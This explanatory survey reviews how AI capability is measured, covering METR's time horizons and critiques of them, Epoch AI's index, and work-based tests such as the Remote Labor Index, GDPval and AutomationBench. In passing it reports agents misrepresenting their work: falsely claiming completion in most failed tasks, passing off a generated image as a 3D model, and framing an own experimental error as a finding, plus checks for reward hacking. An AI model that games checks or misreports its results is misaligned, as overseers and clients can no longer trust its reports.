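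METR's solution was to express difficulty as the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. One of the longest, which takes about 30 hours, is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check the attempts for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

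$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve passes through 80%, is $h_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If *β* is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

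A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, so their times are best compared to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An established employee who knew the project might finish the same task much sooner.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

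Most of the estimates below come from Lee's account of the chart. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the collection in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
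| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |

METR's 95% confidence intervals for time horizons ran from roughly half to twice the estimate for the older models, but have since become much wider. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

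Errors of that size are too small to account for the growth. The horizon grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.4 months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum analysis, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the companies' compute, and Epoch AI made a similar prediction.

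Forecasters who know the chart well have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached half her guess within weeks. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

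In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reproduces a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is above Cotra's January guess and well below her March one, but Todd inferred it from Anthropic's scores on other benchmarks.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

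Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures left, each one has a large effect on the curve. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours when its researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours. METR found a statistical mistake in March, and the estimate is now about 12 hours. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

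Adding longer tasks, the obvious remedy, would be expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also points out that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do such a task.

A deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that very long tasks may not be single tasks. Several people can't usefully split the hour-long task of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project can usually be split, and teams often work better when it is. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, and so do whole jobs, with some copies managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough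 for people who never see the whole might itself take two months. Experiments by Motwani and colleagues support this doubt on a small scale, since their model could solve separate arithmetic problems and still fail to connect them.

METR is looking for other measures. A comment in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests that METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one alternative, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR's first estimates for six models, based on a public contest to train a small language model faster, ranged from $0 to $3,300.

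On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added open-ended tasks whose results people have to judge, and the models did much worse on those.

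### One failure rate or many

Halfway reliable is a low standard for an employee. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out what a 50% horizon implies for higher standards. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. Its probability of finishing then halves with every additional stretch of length $h_{50}$:

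$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives $t = h_{50} \times \log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, the factor is about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should therefore complete 3.9-hour tasks 80% of the time and ten-minute tasks 99% of the time.

METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is just over one hour, not the predicted 3.9 hours. Earlier models also fell short of the predicted ratio. tdo collected 80% horizons of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, which are 0.22 and 0.18 of their 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.09. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled and the 80% horizon rose by seven minutes.

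One possible explanation is that the models have very different failure rates on different kinds of task. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures occurred at random, nearly all the tasks would have mixed results.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 46 hours on 60% of tasks and one hour on the other 40%. Its 50% horizon is then 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 56 minutes, close to METR's figures for Opus 4.6. The last column of the table shows a logistic curve drawn through METR's two horizons for that model.

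| Time a person needs | Success with one failure rate | Success with the mixture | Curve through METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 79% | 81% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 59% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 29% | 31% |

The two kinds of agent would need different fixes. Reasoning training is good at reducing slips, and an agent with one failure rate gets better at everything when it makes fewer of them. An agent like the one in the mixture is already strong on most tasks but has almost no chance on the others once they take more than an hour or two, so someone has to find out which tasks those are and perhaps build environments for them. That would be closer to Patel's picture of companies adding skills one at a time.

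But the mismatch may partly come from the method. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. When a model starts solving a few more of the longest tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. A few faulty short tasks would have a similar effect. An agent's risk of failure may also decline as it gets further into a task, perhaps because misunderstood instructions mostly cause failures early on. That would also lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that is right, the ratio has largely recovered, which would be odd if the cause were a permanent feature of how these models fail.

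METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks would be enough to make the estimate unreliable.

### Few testers, tidy tasks and an odd unit

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes how METR measured human performance. Most of the original tasks came from the HCAST collection, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, primarily through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks on the chart, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin argues that three acquaintances of METR's staff can't represent the world's software engineers. He also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewards slowness. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks have published solutions that models may have memorized.

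The sample is as small as he says, but the pay is less of a problem than he suggests, because METR also offered a bonus to the fastest person to finish each task. The bonus was a full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. At $75 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, dragging the work out for an extra hour would earn $75, while finishing first would earn a $300 bonus.

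*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the measured human completion times could affect METR's results. If the times were systematically wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, which could make the trend itself wrong.

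Witkin's complaint about realism is harder to answer. METR's tasks involve no other people, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that change only when the agent changes them. METR scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", and in its original paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that even the messier half was fairly tidy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR's researchers would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

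METR replies that the trend looked similar for messier and tidier tasks, although success was lower on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness delays progress rather than preventing it, at least up to a messiness score of 8. The task set contains no tasks that score 15, so it provides no evidence about work that messy.

A benchmark can grade realistic tasks in an unrealistic way. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench, a popular test of program repairs, rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions.

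In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but think the unit makes no sense. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends on its length. By choosing longer or shorter passages, they argue, one could build a reasonable test on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 30 seconds and another on which it had a horizon of 20 minutes. They conclude that nobody can use the chart to predict anything. A year later, Marcus objected that 50% success has nothing to do with reliability, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from bigger models.

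A time horizon has no meaning apart from the tasks behind it. METR acknowledges this and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons can still measure growth in ability if the same proportional increase represents the same gain anywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether this holds for METR's horizons, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The paper estimated from the data how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

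This counts against reading the chart as a steady climb, but it doesn't support the view that progress is an illusion. Models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months. Since then, the horizon has doubled faster on the harder part.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data instead of an exponential and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR considers S-curves a poor choice because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. For example, when an exponential has reached 12 hours, an S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 1,000 hours has reached 11.9, and one with a ceiling of 100 hours has reached 10.7. These differences are too small to detect when the estimate's interval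 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

Later estimates don't support an early turning point. The horizon grew by about one hour a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and by about three hours a month between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. It could still level off at a higher value. Measured horizons must also flatten once METR's task set has no harder tasks left, whatever the models can do, and this could easily be mistaken for a limit on the models themselves.

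### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the reliability of the best models on easy questions. They developed the exam's 544 questions, which people find simple, from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

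A fall of about 11 points when a model repeats the exam means its errors are spread over many questions that it usually gets right. If the errors came from a few questions that the model could never do, repeating the exam would barely change its score. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, would be right five times in a row 86% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how hard a problem a model can solve but hide its failures on easy ones. Their questions overstate how often models fail at easy problems, because they were chosen from those a model had already got wrong. Still, if a model makes even rare mistakes on simple tasks, a supervisor has to check all its work, which makes it less valuable even if it can also solve very hard problems.

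Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits one explanation Patel mentions for slow progress in computer use, a shortage of good visual training material. Better text prediction and more reasoning practice won't necessarily fix these perception errors.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

Because every benchmark wears out, Epoch AI joins many of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model *m* a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

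$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers rarely run old and new models on all the same benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

The index and METR's chart show similar progress. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the two measures used different kinds of task, since both depend mostly on tasks that a computer can score.

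Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index from a different set of benchmarks, and the choice of version can affect the conclusion. According to a passage quoted under a post by Todd, outside observers placed Claude Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version made it look like six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replies that both readings used the same Anthropic data, so the source of the disagreement is also disputed. METR used Anthropic's index to estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

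A single number also doesn't show differences that users notice. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores the same as Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, despite complaints from its users.

### Easy to train on, easy to test

Benchmarks and reasoning training need nearly the same kind of task, one that can be checked and repeated. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 attempts, which must all start from identical conditions and be scored by a rule that leaves no room for dispute. A new automatically scored task is, in effect, also a new training environment. So the work that is easiest to measure is also the work companies can train on most intensively, even if no developer ever sees the test.

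Suppose 40% of a job is checkable work and 60% is work that somebody has to judge. A new generation of models goes from 50% to 90% success on the checkable part and from 20% to 30% on the rest. A benchmark made of checkable tasks would show a gain of 40 points, but the gain across the whole job is 22 points, and the model still fails at 46% of the work. These figures are invented, but real benchmarks of checkable tasks also overstate the gain across a whole job. Yin and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their small models, which improved less at open-ended requests when trained on mathematics than when trained on open-ended requests themselves.

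Developers can make the imbalance worse on purpose. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observe that companies sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. Keeping the test tasks secret, as ARC Prize does, doesn't fully prevent this.

A programmer's review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argues that when a model is given a month's work, the most important factor is whether the result can be tested automatically. The length of the work predicts little about the outcome. The reviewer is sure that within five years some model will succeed half the time on month-long work that has such a test. If there is no test, mistakes can go unnoticed and may have consequences.

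Benchmarks are a poor guide to progress on uncheckable work, but this doesn't imply that the progress is slow. METR found similar exponential trends when it applied its method to other fields, though the horizons differed in length. In 2025 its horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A field whose horizons are 100 times shorter but double every four months is only 27 months behind. If they double once a year, the field is almost seven years behind and the gap keeps growing. However, the other fields METR studied also had automatic scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how fast AI is improving at work without it. Tests built from paid projects come closer to measuring this, as do records such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, where success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

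In its November update, METR tried to measure judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers marked the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

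That looks like real improvement on work with no answer key, from a low starting point. But the evidence is a few verbal grades from one organization's staff, on work they do themselves, and it can't be turned into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. METR can in theory run 1,000 automatically scored attempts in a day, but somebody has to read every evaluation that a model designs.

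## Tests built from real paid work

Other researchers give AI assignments that clients or employers once paid people to do, then have people judge whether the results would be acceptable. These tests are expensive to grade, slow and usually small, but they come closer than coding benchmarks to measuring the work an employer would pay for.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test made of freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI built it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they began with 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and professionally done. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief,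 the necessary files, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because some projects were very large.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of them accept. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but agreement would be high even by chance when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on borderline work will matter more as models improve.

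The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Its designers left out physical labour, direct work with clients (such as tutoring and customer service), and projects with slow results, such as improving a website's search ranking. The last two exclusions remove much of the work that Patel thinks models can't practise. A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to replace a freelancer who spends half the week finding out what clients want.

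The best published results have risen quickly:

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% | about 38 |

An earlier count for Fable 5, on 218 projects, gave 16.1%. With samples of this size, sampling error alone puts the 95% interval for the 15.8% figure at about 12% to 21%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance, but the rise since October 2025 is far too large for that. Anthropic has since released two stronger versions of Fable, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

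Part of the rise comes from better software around the models. In the first runs, agents could spend at most $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the last three models in the table ran in their makers' own coding agents and could also operate a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent played a demanding client, and the first kept revising until the second accepted the work or the budget ran out.

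No older model in the published results ran under these conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the increase since 2025 came from the new software. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both used that software, so it can't explain why Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects.

One client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5 did best of the three new models on this project, though still not well enough for a client to accept the work. On another project, redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone, Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but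 it rounded off the prongs holding the stone in a way that a professional would consider careless.

### Why people still have to judge

The faked bathroom picture also shows why these projects would be hard to use for reasoning training. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and inspects them as a client would. The center adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.3%, respectively.

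People must therefore have rejected more than half of the work that the judge accepted from each model. If a company trained a model with this judge, most of the rewards would go to unacceptable projects, and the model would learn to produce more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale when they trained a model with a weak judge of medical answers. The Center for AI Safety thinks its judge fails because catching a fake requires skill with professional software, which the AI workers also lack. If so, the judge should improve as the workers do. It already ranks models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether to pay for a job.

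### GDPval and its successor

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different impression. It tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared an AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the AI's result at least as good.

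Mollick writes in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that grading took about an hour per question and that the human experts narrowly won. The AI lost mainly because of bad formatting and failures to follow instructions exactly, rather than factual errors. He expected the next generation of models to win. The top score is now above 85%, which means experts prefer the professional's version in fewer than one comparison in six.

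Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context. This partly supports the common explanation that GDPval scores are high because the tasks are short and fully specified and the model gets the files it needs. But full instructions and files can't be the main reason why GDPval scores are five times as high as those on the Remote Labor Index, because the index's freelance projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files.

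Task length doesn't explain much either. GDPval's tasks typically take a person several hours, less than the average freelance project, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects did not fall as human working time rose. If anything, it rose slightly. An AI may finish a long coding project in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, which holds for programming but apparently not across a mix of different kinds of work.

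The kind of output is a better explanation. A model that has learned mostly from text can produce a memo or a spreadsheet far more easily than an animation timed to a voiceover. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this, since they were mostly in report writing, data retrieval, image generation and audio, for which the agents had either training or specialized tools. GDPval is good evidence about the documents that office workers produce, and the Remote Labor Index about the design and media work that freelancers sell, but neither is a fair sample of all jobs.

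OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens. That suggests progress on longer office projects too, but outsiders can't run the test or inspect its tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

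GDPval's professionals wrote down everything a model needed to know, but in most jobs people have to find out much of that themselves. Epoch AI tested whether models could do this by giving them work from its own office.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first run, which took place in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

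Epoch AI graded the models' results by the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. It would consider automating a task only if a model met all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Every result would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

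The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks with many acceptable answers. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one.

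In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models on Epoch AI's work. Again there were six models, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's own capabilities index. A high average across benchmarks is evidently not enough for a model to do an employee's work acceptably, even at a small organization whose staff know AI well.

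The test is harsh in two ways. The models got no comments or second try, which a new employee would get if a first draft needed changes. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. In October it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that work. Because the test keeps only the tasks that models haven't mastered, they will keep failing it until they can do almost all of the job. The test also covers only a few tasks at one research organization, where the work may be unusually hard to specify.

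### Routine office work and scattered files

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on routine office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes how each task simulates a company with customer records, spreadsheets and email. In one example, an agent has to record that a deal has closed and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name, the spreadsheet lists both an old and a current exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email the agent must find. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the right records changed and the right people got the message, and any mistake fails the whole task.

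The top overall score was 9.9% in April 2026, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* (2026), and LLM Stats lists 17.4% for Fable 5 in June. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% by September. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best results by business function on Zapier's leaderboard range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

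Fable 5.1's September score of 31.4% understates the model's ability, because its safety filter blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks and an older model had to complete them. An employer would face the same interruptions, but they don't show that the training method has reached a limit.

Strict scoring, which counts a task as complete only if it passes every check, makes progress look more sudden than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 checks for 657 tasks, or about 18 per task. If the checks are independent, their success rates multiply, like those of the steps in a long task, so a score of 9.9% corresponds to passing 88% of the checks, and 53.9% to passing 96.6%. The error rate per check fell to between a third and a quarter of what it was, while the number of completed tasks rose more than fivefold. These figures are rough because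 real errors tend to occur together. For the same reason that small changes per check have large effects on task scores, Epoch AI's 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. A model that met each of 18 independent criteria 65% of the time would meet them all about once in 2,300 attempts.

Scores have also risen on a more generous measure. *AutomationBench-AA*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, counts the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a business rule. The leading model scored 48.6% in July, and Gemini 4 Neon now scores 79.3%.

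The company's own test, AA-Briefcase, makes the missing context much harder to find. Its projects would last several weeks, and the information is spread over thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones handled the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

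Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents on assignments from working professionals. Its developers wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. In July, agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, IBTimes UK reports. The November scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the July figure.

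### What separates 3% from 85%

The tests differ in so many ways that the scores can't be put on one scale:

| Test | Size of a task | Context | Output | Judge | Best result reported above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Several hours | Supplied | Mostly documents | Professionals, blind | Above 85% |
| AutomationBench | At most 50 steps | Hidden in a simulated company | Updated records, messages | Program | 53.9% |
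| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours | Supplied | Designs, video, audio, code | Trained evaluators | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Several weeks | Scattered over thousands of files | Spreadsheets, slides, memos | Criteria set in advance | 3% |
| Epoch AI's staff work | One regular task | What a new employee gets | Graphics, reports, data tools, plans | Employer's criteria | No model met the standard |

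GDPval and AA-Briefcase are the most informative pair, because both mostly call for ordinary office documents. The large difference between models' scores on them suggests that finding and connecting information is a bigger obstacle than writing up the result. The comparison isn't clean, though, because a model must meet every criterion on AA-Briefcase but only has to match a professional on GDPval, and the professional might also have missed some. Nobody has published professionals' scores on AA-Briefcase under the same rule, and they could be well below 100%.

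### Failures that practice could fix

In the first Remote Labor Index runs, 17.6% of failures involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. A project could fail for more than one reason. More training should fix most of these failures, because a program can check that a file opens or that an advertisement lasts 60 seconds, and a company can use those checks to reward the model automatically.

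Weak vision and clumsy use of software also look fixable through training, though this may take better visual data as well as more reinforcement learning. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and worked in about half the time. TecAdmin lists a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1 of the test. Models that operate design software well should make fewer design errors, such as misshapen bathrooms.

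The most common failure in those first runs, at 45.6%, was work of amateur quality. This failure is harder to classify, because a childish drawing may come from poor visual skill or from an inability to see that the drawing is childish. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic agent improved results. AI workers rated their own output too highly, but a separate agent assigned to find faults could detect some of the problems. Models can therefore already exercise at least part of the missing judgment when another agent prompts them to, and developers might train them to do it without prompting.

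Training may also reduce false reports of success, for the same reason. Zapier found that earlier Claude, Gemini and GPT models had claimed to complete the task in 72% to 91% of the cases they failed. In a simulated company, the program that checks the records could also check whether the agent's report is true, and a developer could reward honest reports.

GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget would be much harder to remove through training, because no program could detect that the missing answers came from a badly designed experiment and not from a limitation of the models in it. A company could build exercises around that particular error, but a good researcher has to notice errors that nobody has listed. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick likewise found that its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations and had become harder to describe.

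These tests provide less evidence about memory. Every system starts each task afresh, so the scores can't show whether a system that remembered its last 50 corrections would do better. The crowded chart suggests that examples in the context window can't replace months of experience, because the many graphics Fable 5.1 received didn't teach it Epoch AI's style. But the basic charting task shows that models can meet Epoch AI's standard on simpler graphics without learning on the job.

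### A steady rise from a low level

The pass rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold in less than a year. In October 2025, models performed at an expert level in mathematics but failed 97.5% of the index's freelance projects, which was strong evidence that benchmark scores had little to do with employment. If that gap had persisted, it would have supported the view that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning was a dead end. People who hold the strongest form of that view now need a reason other than the scores to expect the rise to stop.

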